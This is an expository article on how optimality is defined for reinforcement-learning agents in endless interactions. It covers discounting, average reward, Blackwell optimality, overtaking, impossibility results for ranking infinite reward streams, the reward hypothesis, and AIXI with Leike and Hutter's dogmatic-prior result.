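# Optimality over endless interaction, and the workable standards used for learning agents

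## What is an endless interaction between an agent and its environment?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act by trial and error. An agent here is any system that takes actions one after another and, after each, receives information and a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, traces the field's origins to cybernetics and several older sciences, among them statistics and psychology.

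Many of the tasks that researchers set learning agents come to an end, such as a game that finishes before the next one begins from the same opening position. Most of the field's common test problems have this form, as Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Other tasks have no last step, or none that anyone can name in advance. The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, uses a learning system to match drivers with riders, hundreds of millions of times a year according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) in *Position*. Theorists idealise such tasks as interactions that go on for ever. It is then natural to call an agent optimal if no other agent would do better over the whole infinite future, but this idea is hard to make precise. Attempts to do so, and the more modest standards that researchers use instead, start from a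 common description of an agent and its environment.

### Histories, environments and policies

At each numbered time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. In the robot example from Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), actions move motors and send data over a network, observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), the designer instead chooses a function that computes the reward from the agent's past actions and observations. This is only a formal difference from receiving the reward directly. Leike also assumes that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

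The *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives, for every history and action, the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every history.

Under these definitions, what happens next in an environment may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago. A policy already includes any learning that the agent does. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that predicts electricity prices and adjusts its weights after every observation. In the terms used here, the network has a single policy even though its weights change, because the network and its training procedure together fix the probability of each prediction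 after any history. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats "agent" and "policy" as two words for the same thing.

The description places the agent outside its environment, with actions and observations as the only contact between them. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, whose computers are part of the world they act on.

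The running example is a small environment that Kumar and colleagues use as an illustration. Each action tosses one of two coins, and the observation is heads or tails. Let heads give a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0. Each coin has a *bias*, its probability of landing heads, and the agent knows neither bias at first. Statisticians have long studied the same problem with a row of slot machines with unknown odds in place of the coins, and they call it the bandit problem.

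### From single steps to infinite histories

Suppose coin 1 has bias 0.6, coin 2 has bias 0.5, and the agent's policy is to pick a coin at random at each step. We can calculate the probability that the interaction begins with heads on coin 1, tails on coin 1, tails on coin 2 and heads on coin 1. The agent makes these four choices with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. Given those choices, the coins land this way with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072. The probability of the whole sequence is the product, 0.0045.

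The same calculation works for any policy π and environment μ. If a₁, a₂, … are the actions and e₁, e₂, … are the observations with their rewards, the probability of a history of n steps is

π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … , up to step n.

We can collect all the π terms into one factor and the μ terms into another. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) builds on this split and makes explicit the assumption behind it, that the agent chooses each action before it sees the observation that follows. The split helps a learner compare how well two candidate environments explain the same history. The policy's factor is the same for both and cancels, so the evidence about the coins does not depend on why the agent chose to toss them.

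The formula covers only finite histories. Extending the product for ever does not help, because under the random policy above it shrinks towards zero with every further toss, so each infinite history has probability zero. Mathematicians therefore give probabilities to sets of infinite histories. They start with the set of all infinite histories that share a given finite beginning, and give that set the probability of the beginning. These probabilities are consistent, because the probabilities of all the one-step continuations of a history add up to the probability of the history itself.

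By a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea, published around 1950, exactly one probability distribution over infinite histories agrees with all of these numbers. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, gives a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean has verified. The proof has to show that no probability is lost in the limit. That is, if each set in a sequence is contained in the one before and is defined by a finite number of steps, and the sets' probabilities all stay above some positive number, then some infinite history belongs to every set. The proof constructs such a history one step at a time.

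A policy and an environment together determine the probability of events that no finite history can confirm, such as the agent tossing coin 2 only finitely many times or the share of heads tending to 0.6.

### Value, and the best policy for a known environment

To say that one policy is better than another, one needs a measure of how good an infinite history is. Let u be a function that gives each infinite history a number, its worth. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected worth of the infinite history that the two produce:

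V(π, μ) = the average of u over infinite histories, weighted by their probability under π and μ.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work at this level of generality in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In most of the literature, u adds up rewards, for example as a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. One can also define the value after a given history by averaging u over the infinite histories that continue it.

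A policy is *optimal* for an environment if no policy has a higher value there. Under Leike's definition, this must hold after every history, including histories that the policy itself would never produce. A designer who knows the environment can calculate such a policy. If only the next ten rewards count, the designer starts with the histories of nine steps, works out the expected reward of each possible action after each history, and keeps the largest. For each history of eight steps, the designer then adds each action's expected reward to the average of the numbers just found for the histories it may lead to, again keeps the largest, and continues this way back to the start. An infinite future has no last step to begin from, but if distant rewards carry little enough weight, cutting the calculation off far ahead changes the result very little. For two coins of known bias, this calculation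 is unnecessary because the optimal policy is to toss the coin with the higher bias every time.

An optimal policy may not exist, even when the designer knows everything about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, "wait" and "take". The first time the agent takes, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It receives no other reward, and this one counts the same however late it comes. Taking at step 10 gives 0.9, and taking at step 100 gives 0.99. The agent can always get more by waiting one more step before it takes, but it gets nothing if it waits for ever. No policy is therefore optimal, although there are policies with values arbitrarily close to 1.

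The problem is that u jumps, since the history in which the agent waits forever is worth 0, while histories that match it for a million steps and then end in "take" are worth almost 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists whenever u has no such jumps, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same worth. Leike reaches a similar guarantee for sums of rewards. If there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the weights on future rewards have a finite total, then every environment has an optimal policy that never randomises.

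### Why a learner cannot simply follow the optimal policy

The optimal policy is defined for a single environment, but an agent that has yet to learn does not know which environment it is in. Suppose that in case A coin 1 always lands heads and coin 2 always lands tails, and that in case B the reverse is true. If a policy tosses coin 1 first with probability q, its expected first reward is q in case A and 1 − q in case B, while the optimal policy for each case gets 1. Every policy therefore falls short by at least one half in A or in B, however well it learns afterwards. The optimal policy for A always tosses coin 1, so it earns nothing in B.

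Leike separates *planning*, where the true environment is given, from *learning*, where the agent has to find out about the environment from its history. In planning, it is clear what an optimal policy is, but computing one is difficult. In learning, Leike's goal is to choose a single policy that gathers high reward in any environment of some class, and he deliberately leaves open how to weigh more reward in some environments against less in others. Most proposed standards differ in how they make this trade-off.

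A learner can at least keep track of what it has found out. It commonly starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possibilities, and revises it by the rules of probability after each observation. For the coins, the simplest prior treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each coin. Under this uniform prior, if a coin has come up heads w times in n tosses, the chance that its next toss lands heads is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Here is how the four-toss history from earlier changes the two numbers.

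| Toss | Coin | Result | Reward | Chance of heads next, coin 1 | Chance of heads next, coin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | heads | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | heads | 1 | 3/5 | 1/3 |

After these results, coin 1 looks better, but the probability that coin 2 has the higher bias is still exactly one in five. An agent that tossed only coin 1 from here on would never find out which coin has the higher bias.

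Kumar and colleagues note two ways to read such a table. It may record an agent's opinion about two fixed but unknown biases. It may equally describe a single, fully specified environment, in which the chance of heads on each toss is the number in the table and so depends on the history. Nothing the agent observes could distinguish the two readings. In the fully specified environment an optimal policy makes sense again, though how useful it is to the learner then depends on the prior.

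### States, and what goes when they go

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning also assumes that the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). In an MDP, the agent is always in some *state*, which it can observe. The move from one state to the next is called a transition. The probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state. An optimal policy can therefore ignore the history and choose each action from the current state.

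Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in state 65. It takes action 2, gets a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. Its next action gives a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65, where it takes action 2 again. This time it gets 5 and lands in state 44. The agent has now tried action 2 in state 65 twice. If it can keep returning to that state, it can average over any number of trials. Much of what researchers can prove about learning in MDPs depends on this kind of repetition. Two coins with fixed biases form an MDP with only one state, which recurs at every step.

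Formally, one can turn any environment into an MDP by taking the whole history as the state. However, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) notes that no state then ever repeats, since each history is longer than the last. A shorter summary of the history may not help. For the coins under a uniform prior, an agent needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails so far on each coin, but their total rises by one with every toss, so no set of counts repeats either.

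Bowling and Elelimy criticize the MDP itself less than the assumptions usually made with it, such as a finite number of states and the possibility of getting from any state to any other. They argue that nobody can reset the real world, just as a reader cannot return to the state of not having read their paper. Nobody can therefore estimate a policy's expected total reward by running it repeatedly from the same start. Behdin and colleagues similarly say that once a history has occurred, such an agent can never be in that exact situation again, and from then on it acts in an environment that this history has already altered.

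An agent can still learn when states never recur. The history of coin tosses never repeats, but an agent can learn each coin's bias by assuming that it stays the same from one toss to the next. In an MDP, the recurring states provide this link between past and future. Without them, an agent needs some other assumption about what carries over, and that assumption may be wrong. The agent also loses any assurance that it can go back and correct a mistake.

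### Three difficulties

Even with two coins, we have to resolve three difficulties before this description gives us a usable standard for learning agents. One is that the future is infinite. Suppose the biases are again 0.6 and 0.5, and compare an agent that tosses coin 1 forever with an agent that tosses coin 2 a thousand times and then switches to coin 1 for good. Both collect infinite reward, so we can't rank them by total reward. Even if we know the biases, we still have to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones.

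Not knowing the environment makes the agent's problem difficult even when the interaction lasts only two tosses. The agent has to give up some reward to find out which coin is better, and the right amount to give up depends on the biases it is trying to discover. One form of regret is how much less reward the agent earns than a policy that had the right information from the start.

The last difficulty is that an agent has limited time and computing power. Suppose a designer has chosen the uniform prior and wants the policy that collects the most reward on average over 100 tosses. The backward calculation described above has to cover every possible set of counts. There are about 4.6 million of these with two coins, which a computer can handle easily, but about 3 × 10²² with ten coins, even though the interaction still lasts only 100 steps.

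## How can two infinite streams of reward be compared?

Suppose the designer knows the environment completely, so the agent has nothing to learn. Each policy then produces a known, infinite stream of expected rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, one for each step, and choosing between two policies means choosing between two streams. The simplest measure is *total reward*, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … . It works if the rewards shrink quickly enough for the sum to be finite, but it cannot distinguish the two coin-tossing agents from before, one that always tosses coin 1 (bias 0.6) and one that wastes its first thousand tosses on coin 2 (bias 0.5) before switching to coin 1.

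### Discounting

The usual remedy is the *discounted sum*

V(γ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step has the discounted sum 1/(1 − γ), so bounded rewards always give a finite value and any two streams have a definite order. With the two coins, the agent that always tosses coin 1 comes out ahead at every γ. Its lead is about 1 when γ is 0.9, about 10 when γ is 0.99 and about 63 when γ is 0.999. As γ approaches 1 the lead approaches 100, which is the expected reward that the other agent gave up.

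The drawback is that distant rewards hardly count. When γ is 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away has about 1/23,000 of the weight of a reward now. A designer who wants an agent to do well forever may see no reason to give later rewards so little weight, and has no obvious way to choose γ.

### Average reward

A designer can avoid the choice of γ by looking at the long-run reward per step, the *average reward* or *gain*:

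g = lim inf (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T goes to infinity.

The definition uses the limit inferior ("lim inf") because the average reward may never settle. For example, suppose a stream pays 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps, and so on, doubling the length of each stretch. Its running average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, here 1/3, so it is a worst-case measure of long-run average reward.

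Kumar and colleagues adopt average reward as their objective for agents that never stop learning, because it favours skills that take a long time to build up. Its main defect, which they also point out, is that it ignores bad performance over any finite period, however long. Suppose two agents are identical except that one takes the same action for its first 10,000 steps, whatever happens, and earns nothing in that time and 0.6 per step afterwards. Its average is 0.594 after a million steps, 0.599994 after a billion, and exactly 0.6 in the limit, so the bad start does not lower its score.

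Kumar and colleagues think that the defect matters less than it seems. In one variant of their coin environment, a new coin with a new bias may replace either coin at any step. A slow learner then loses reward after every replacement, which lowers its average. This addresses the worry about agents that are always slow, but a single bad stretch at the start still doesn't affect the average. For that case, they only hypothesize that limits on an agent's capacity may make a second criterion unnecessary.

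### Bias, and the orders beyond it

The natural second criterion is to add up how far each reward lies above or below the average:

b = (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + … .

This number is the *bias* of the policy, which is unrelated to the bias of a coin. It is 0 for the agent that always tosses coin 1, −100 for the agent that wastes a thousand tosses, and −6,000 for the agent with the bad start. Sometimes the sum oscillates. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the running sums are 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, …. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) therefore defines bias as the long-run average of the running sums, which is 1/4 here. The stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … has the same gain but a bias of −1/4.

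Streams can tie on bias as well. A single reward of 1 at step 1 and a single reward of 1 at step 2 both have gain 0 and bias 1. To separate them, one puts minus the bias of each state in place of its reward and calculates the bias again. For a single stream this *bias of order one* comes to

b₁ = −[1·(r₁ − g) + 2·(r₂ − g) + 3·(r₃ − g) + …],

which is −1 for the earlier reward and −2 for the later one. The same operation on b₁ gives a bias of order two, and so on without end.

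These quantities all come from the discounted sum. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to γ and shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. For an MDP with finitely many states, and a policy that chooses by the current state alone, the discounted sum for small ρ satisfies

γV(γ) = g/ρ + b + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + … .

When ρ is tiny, each term outweighs everything after it. So comparing two policies first on gain, then on bias, then on the higher-order terms gives the same result as comparing their discounted sums for γ very close to 1.

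A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it has the highest discounted sum for every γ between some threshold and 1. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Pitera and Stettner (2026) recount the argument in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*. For each γ, there is a best policy in which the current state alone determines the action, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind. The discounted sum of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios can cross only finitely often unless they are identical, so the order of the policies stops changing after the last crossing.

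The argument depends on a finite list of policies. Pitera and Stettner note that with infinitely many states, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist without further assumptions. The argument also fails if the designer cares about risk as well as the expected total. The best discounted policy may then have to change its rule from step to step, and there are infinitely many policies that do so.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

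A simple comparison, adapted from Boone and Tuynman, shows how the threshold behaves. Stream E pays 3 once and 2 at every later step. Stream L pays 0 once and 2.1 at every later step. Their discounted sums are

E: 3 + 2γ/(1 − γ)  L: 2.1γ/(1 − γ).

L has the higher sum when 0.1γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 3, that is, when γ exceeds 30/31, or about 0.968. A designer who picks γ = 0.95 gets E, and one who picks γ = 0.99 gets L. If the later rewards of L drop from 2.1 to 2.01, the threshold rises to 300/301, about 0.997, and the designer who picks γ = 0.99 also gets E. As the advantage of L shrinks toward zero, the threshold approaches 1. If the advantage disappears, E is better at every γ and no threshold remains. This abrupt change makes Blackwell optimal policies hard to identify from noisy data.

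No general bound on the threshold is possible while rewards can differ by arbitrarily little. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Their results cover a class of two-player games that includes MDPs as the one-player case. For n states, the interest rate at the threshold is never smaller than

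1 / (4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding the half down. They also construct processes in which it is at most 1/((2W − 1) · Mⁿ⁻¹), so the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable.

In their construction, the agent at the starting state can wait, for a reward of 0, or make an attempt, for a reward of −1. With ten states and M = 10, an attempt succeeds only if nine moves in a row go well. Each does so with probability 1/10, so the chance of success is one in a billion, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Success brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever. An attempt is worth making only if γ is within about a billionth of 1. Under the general bound, no process of this size with rewards between −1 and 1 has a threshold within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

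If no transition involves chance, the thresholds are less extreme. For rewards of fixed size, 1/ρ at the threshold grows no faster than exp(c√n log n), and the worst examples that Allamigeon and colleagues construct reach exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c and c′ are constants. The true rate lies between these two. The threshold matters in practice because solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ above it gives a Blackwell optimal policy, but with many standard methods the work grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

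### Overtaking

Economists use a criterion that needs neither a discount factor nor an average: one stream *overtakes* another if, from some step on, its running total stays ahead. L overtakes E because their totals are level at step 31 and L leads from step 32 onwards. The agent with the bad start never makes up its 6,000 shortfall, so an otherwise identical agent without that start overtakes it.

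Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a close variant of this rule, in which a policy is at least as good as another if its running total is eventually never smaller. They prove that, when the relevant limits exist, a policy with a higher gain always wins under this rule, and if the gains are equal, a policy with a higher bias wins. The result for gain holds because, if the two long-run averages differ by some amount, each running average eventually stays within half that amount of its limit, and from then on the policy with the higher gain has the larger total.

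Overtaking leaves some pairs without any order. Compare 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated for ever with 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated for ever. The running total of the 1, 0, 0, 1 stream minus that of the 0, 1, 1, 0 stream is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and so on. Neither stream stays ahead. Their gains are both 1/2 and their biases are both 0. Discounting does separate them, because the difference between the discounted sums is

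(1 − γ − γ² + γ³)/(1 − γ⁴) = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²),

which is positive for every γ below 1. The 1, 0, 0, 1 stream is ahead by 0.055 when γ is 0.9 and by 0.005 when γ is 0.99, and its lead vanishes as γ approaches 1. Under Blackwell's criterion this stream is strictly better, however small the lead. One can also look only at the limit of the difference. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, take this approach, and by their criterion the two streams are equally good. They show that it ranks more pairs than overtaking does.

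Letting γ approach 1 still doesn't rank every pair of streams. One such pair is a constant reward of 1/2 and a stream whose alternating stretches of 1s and 0s keep doubling in length. If each discounted sum is multiplied by 1 − γ, the constant stream comes to exactly 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the doubling stream keeps swinging above and below 1/2, by a little under 0.003 each way, and the swings never die out. The order of the two streams keeps reversing, so neither Blackwell's criterion nor the limit criterion can rank them.

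*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post about a preprint by Jonsson, reports that the limit criterion can compare any two streams from an MDP with finitely many choices at each step. This is true if there are finitely many states and the policies choose by the current state alone, because the values being compared are then ratios of polynomials, and the difference between two such ratios always has a limit, finite or infinite. It is not true for all policies. An agent that can count its steps and choose a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1 at each one can produce both the doubling stream and the constant one, which the criterion cannot compare.

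### Can any rule rank every pair?

The same question arises in economics, with generations in place of time steps. An impartial planner would want a ranking of infinite streams with three properties. It should be complete and consistent, ordering every pair without cycles. It should be *impartial*, so that swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. And it should satisfy the *Pareto* principle, by which a stream is better than another if it is higher at some steps and lower at none. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no ranking with these properties can also be continuous, where continuity means that strict preferences survive sufficiently small changes to the rewards.

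Such rankings do exist if one gives up continuity, but the proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, argued that the rankings are useless in practice. The paper's first theorem, that each ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams tied, is wrong, and Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in a correction with the same title. The theorem fails because a ranking can treat two streams as equal only when one is a rearrangement of finitely many entries of the other. The axiom of choice then allows a strict order between all remaining pairs, which leaves hardly any ties.

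Greinecker and Nielsen add that the error does not affect the core of *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* Zame proves there that no ranking with the three properties is measurable, so the probability that one random stream ranks above another is not always defined. The axioms behind almost all of classical analysis can neither prove nor refute that such a ranking exists, and nobody can describe one explicitly. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams Comes at the Cost of a Non-Ramsey Set*. Mathematicians use the axiom of choice to prove that non-Ramsey sets exist too, and they have no explicit example of one.

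Every criterion a designer can write down must therefore lack at least one of the three properties. The following applies when rewards are bounded.

| Criterion | Ranks every pair | Impartial between steps | Respects Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum with a fixed γ | yes | no | yes |
| Average reward (lim inf) | yes | yes | no |
| Overtaking | no | yes | yes |
| Limit of discounted sums as γ nears 1 | no | yes | yes |
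| Higher discounted sum at every γ near 1 (Blackwell) | no | no | yes |

### Problems with no best policy

Even when a criterion ranks every pair of policies, there may be no best policy. The earlier choice between "wait" and "take" has a counterpart under average reward. Suppose an agent receives nothing until it stops, and if it stops at step n, it receives 1 − 1/n at that step and at every step afterwards. Its average reward is 1 − 1/n, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never stops gets 0. There is no best policy under the overtaking criterion either, because an agent that waits one step longer gives up one step's reward but receives slightly more at every later step.

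With a fixed discount factor, the problem has a solution. The discounted sum is γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ), and waiting one more step raises it only while n² is less than 1/(1 − γ). The best time to stop is step 4 when γ is 0.9, step 32 when γ is 0.999 and step 317 when γ is 0.99999. Since this time keeps growing as γ approaches 1, no policy is best for all γ near 1, so the problem has no Blackwell optimal policy either. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes finitely many states, and this problem needs infinitely many to record how long the agent has waited.

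Average reward can jump in a way that Wyeth and Hutter rule out in their existence theorem. Two histories that agree for a million steps have nearly the same discounted sum if γ is, say, 0.99, but their average rewards may be 0 and 1. Average reward depends only on what happens in the limit, and a policy can keep postponing the actions that would raise it without ever taking them.

### Which goals can a sum of rewards express?

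So far we have taken the rewards as given and asked only how to weight them. We can also start from what the designer wants and ask when a sum of rewards can represent it. The *reward hypothesis*, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is the conjecture that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions under which it is true.

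They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. Four of their axioms are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
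- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that preferred lotteries have higher expected utility. The rise in utility at each step could serve as the reward, but it might depend on everything that happened before, so an agent would need a complete memory to calculate it.

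The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Let t·A be the lottery A with one extra step t placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. Placing the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). For any history h the equation becomes

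u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this again to the steps inside h gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + … , a sum whose discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the five axioms.

The theorem doesn't determine how patient the agent should be. A constant γ of 0.9 satisfies the axioms, and so does a constant γ of 1, which brings back undiscounted totals and the need for something like overtaking. Bowling and colleagues show that γ = 1 corresponds to a stronger axiom, additivity, from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find that without additivity, a reward signal alone may not be enough to express the preferences, and the agent needs a second signal that multiplies later rewards. The completeness axiom covers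 only lotteries over finite histories, but Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their eventual running totals. The axioms can therefore hold at every finite length while this rule fails to rank a policy that produces 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated against one that produces 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated. They describe the rule as one simple way among several to handle infinite sequences.

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose expected energy use stays within a limit. It prefers a slow plan within the limit to a fast plan that exceeds it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a very economical third plan, both mixtures may fall within the limit. The company then prefers the mixture that contains the fast plan, which violates the independence axiom. A goal such as "do the opposite of what you did last time" breaks the fifth axiom, because the first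 step determines which continuation is better. The designer can sometimes repair this by adding the missing information to the state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the axioms also excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, which is harder to repair. The paper recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's purpose.

### Utility over whole histories

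Wyeth and Hutter's utility u assigns a number to each whole history, and that number need not depend on rewards. A designer might, for example, value a history by how much the agent has discovered.

Wyeth and Hutter also assign a utility to finite histories, because an interaction that could continue forever may end early. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3 if ending means death, with no further reward.

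Wyeth and Hutter consider a different reading, in which the end of the description means only that nobody knows what comes next. They then assume the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. If a reward of 0 is possible and none is negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step, and both readings give the same value. But in the example, every reward is at least 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at each step. This adds 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, raising it to 4/3, which is higher than the value of the safe policy.

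## Does a prior over environments settle which agent is best?

So far the designer has known the environment, but a learner doesn't know it in advance. In the example of the two rigged coins, no policy was best both in case A, where only coin 1 lands heads, and in case B, where only coin 2 does. A prior resolves this by giving each case a weight. If A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3, the expected reward of the first toss is 0.7 with coin 1 and 0.3 with coin 2. Either toss reveals the case, so the best policy starts with coin 1 and switches if it lands tails.

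In general, a prior gives each environment ν in some class a weight w(ν). The score of a policy π is its weighted average value,

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments in the class,

and a policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no policy has a higher score. The weighted average of the environments is called the *mixture*. It is itself an environment, so a Bayes-optimal policy exists under the conditions given earlier for known environments. With rewards between 0 and 1, we can divide each discounted sum by the total weight of the remaining steps, so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. All values below are on this scale.

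Which agent is best now depends on the weights. A designer can make a reasonable case for the uniform prior over two coins, but it is much less clear which prior suits an agent that might meet any environment.

### The universal prior and AIXI

The most ambitious proposal is to include every environment that a computer program can describe, and to give simpler environments more weight. An environment ν is simple if it has low *Kolmogorov complexity* K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each environment gets weight 2^(−K(ν)), so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. The exact class is slightly larger than the computable environments, because it also contains some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below and some that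 may stop producing observations.

A Bayes-optimal policy for this prior is called *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) traces the prior to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations and Occam's preference for the simplest. In effect, AIXI goes through all programs, discards those that contradict the history, gives shorter ones among the rest more weight, and then plans backwards from the end of its lifetime. No computer can do this exactly, and Hutter offers AIXI as an ideal for practical programs to approximate.

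In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighted score to define intelligence, which they took to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI has the highest *Legg-Hutter intelligence* by construction. Hutter also calls this property *balanced Pareto optimality*. If another policy does better than AIXI in some environments, its weighted gains there are no larger than its weighted losses elsewhere.

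Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI also learns, in the sense that the value it expects from its own policy approaches the policy's true value with probability 1 in every environment of the class. This guarantee does not cover actions that AIXI never takes.

The definition leaves open which universal machine to use. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed extra program, so switching machines changes the complexity of every object by at most a constant. This is harmless for pure prediction, where nothing the learner does affects what comes next. When the universal prior predicts a computable deterministic sequence, the number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of errors.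 In 2009 Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine too, but had no proof.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior over environments does not settle which agent is best. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the actions that would correct that prior. A predictor finds out about its errors because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

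### The dogmatic prior

A universal mixture gives every environment in the class some weight. Leike and Hutter start with any universal mixture, any computable policy π, however poor, and any small positive number ε. They then construct another universal mixture under which the agent follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. They call its prior *dogmatic*.

The construction begins with an environment ν in which observations and rewards have the same probabilities as in ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, the reward is always 0. Since π is computable, ν belongs to the class.

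The new mixture combines ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 100/101 for ν and 1/101 for ξ. Because ξ gives positive weight to every environment, the new mixture does too, so it counts as universal.

If the agent has followed π up to now, everything it has seen was equally probable under ν and ξ. Its history is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the weights are still 100/101 and 1/101, even after a billion steps.

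Let v be the value of continuing with π under ξ. The value under ν is also v, because ξ and ν agree for as long as the agent follows π.

| | Weight | Value of following π | Highest possible value of leaving π |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, where leaving π brings 0 for ever | 100/101 | v | 0 |
| ξ, the original mixture | 1/101 | v | 1 |
| New mixture | | v | 1/101, about 0.0099 |

If v is greater than 0.01, following π is strictly better than leaving it, whatever the agent might find elsewhere. For other values of ε, leaving π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the theorem holds.

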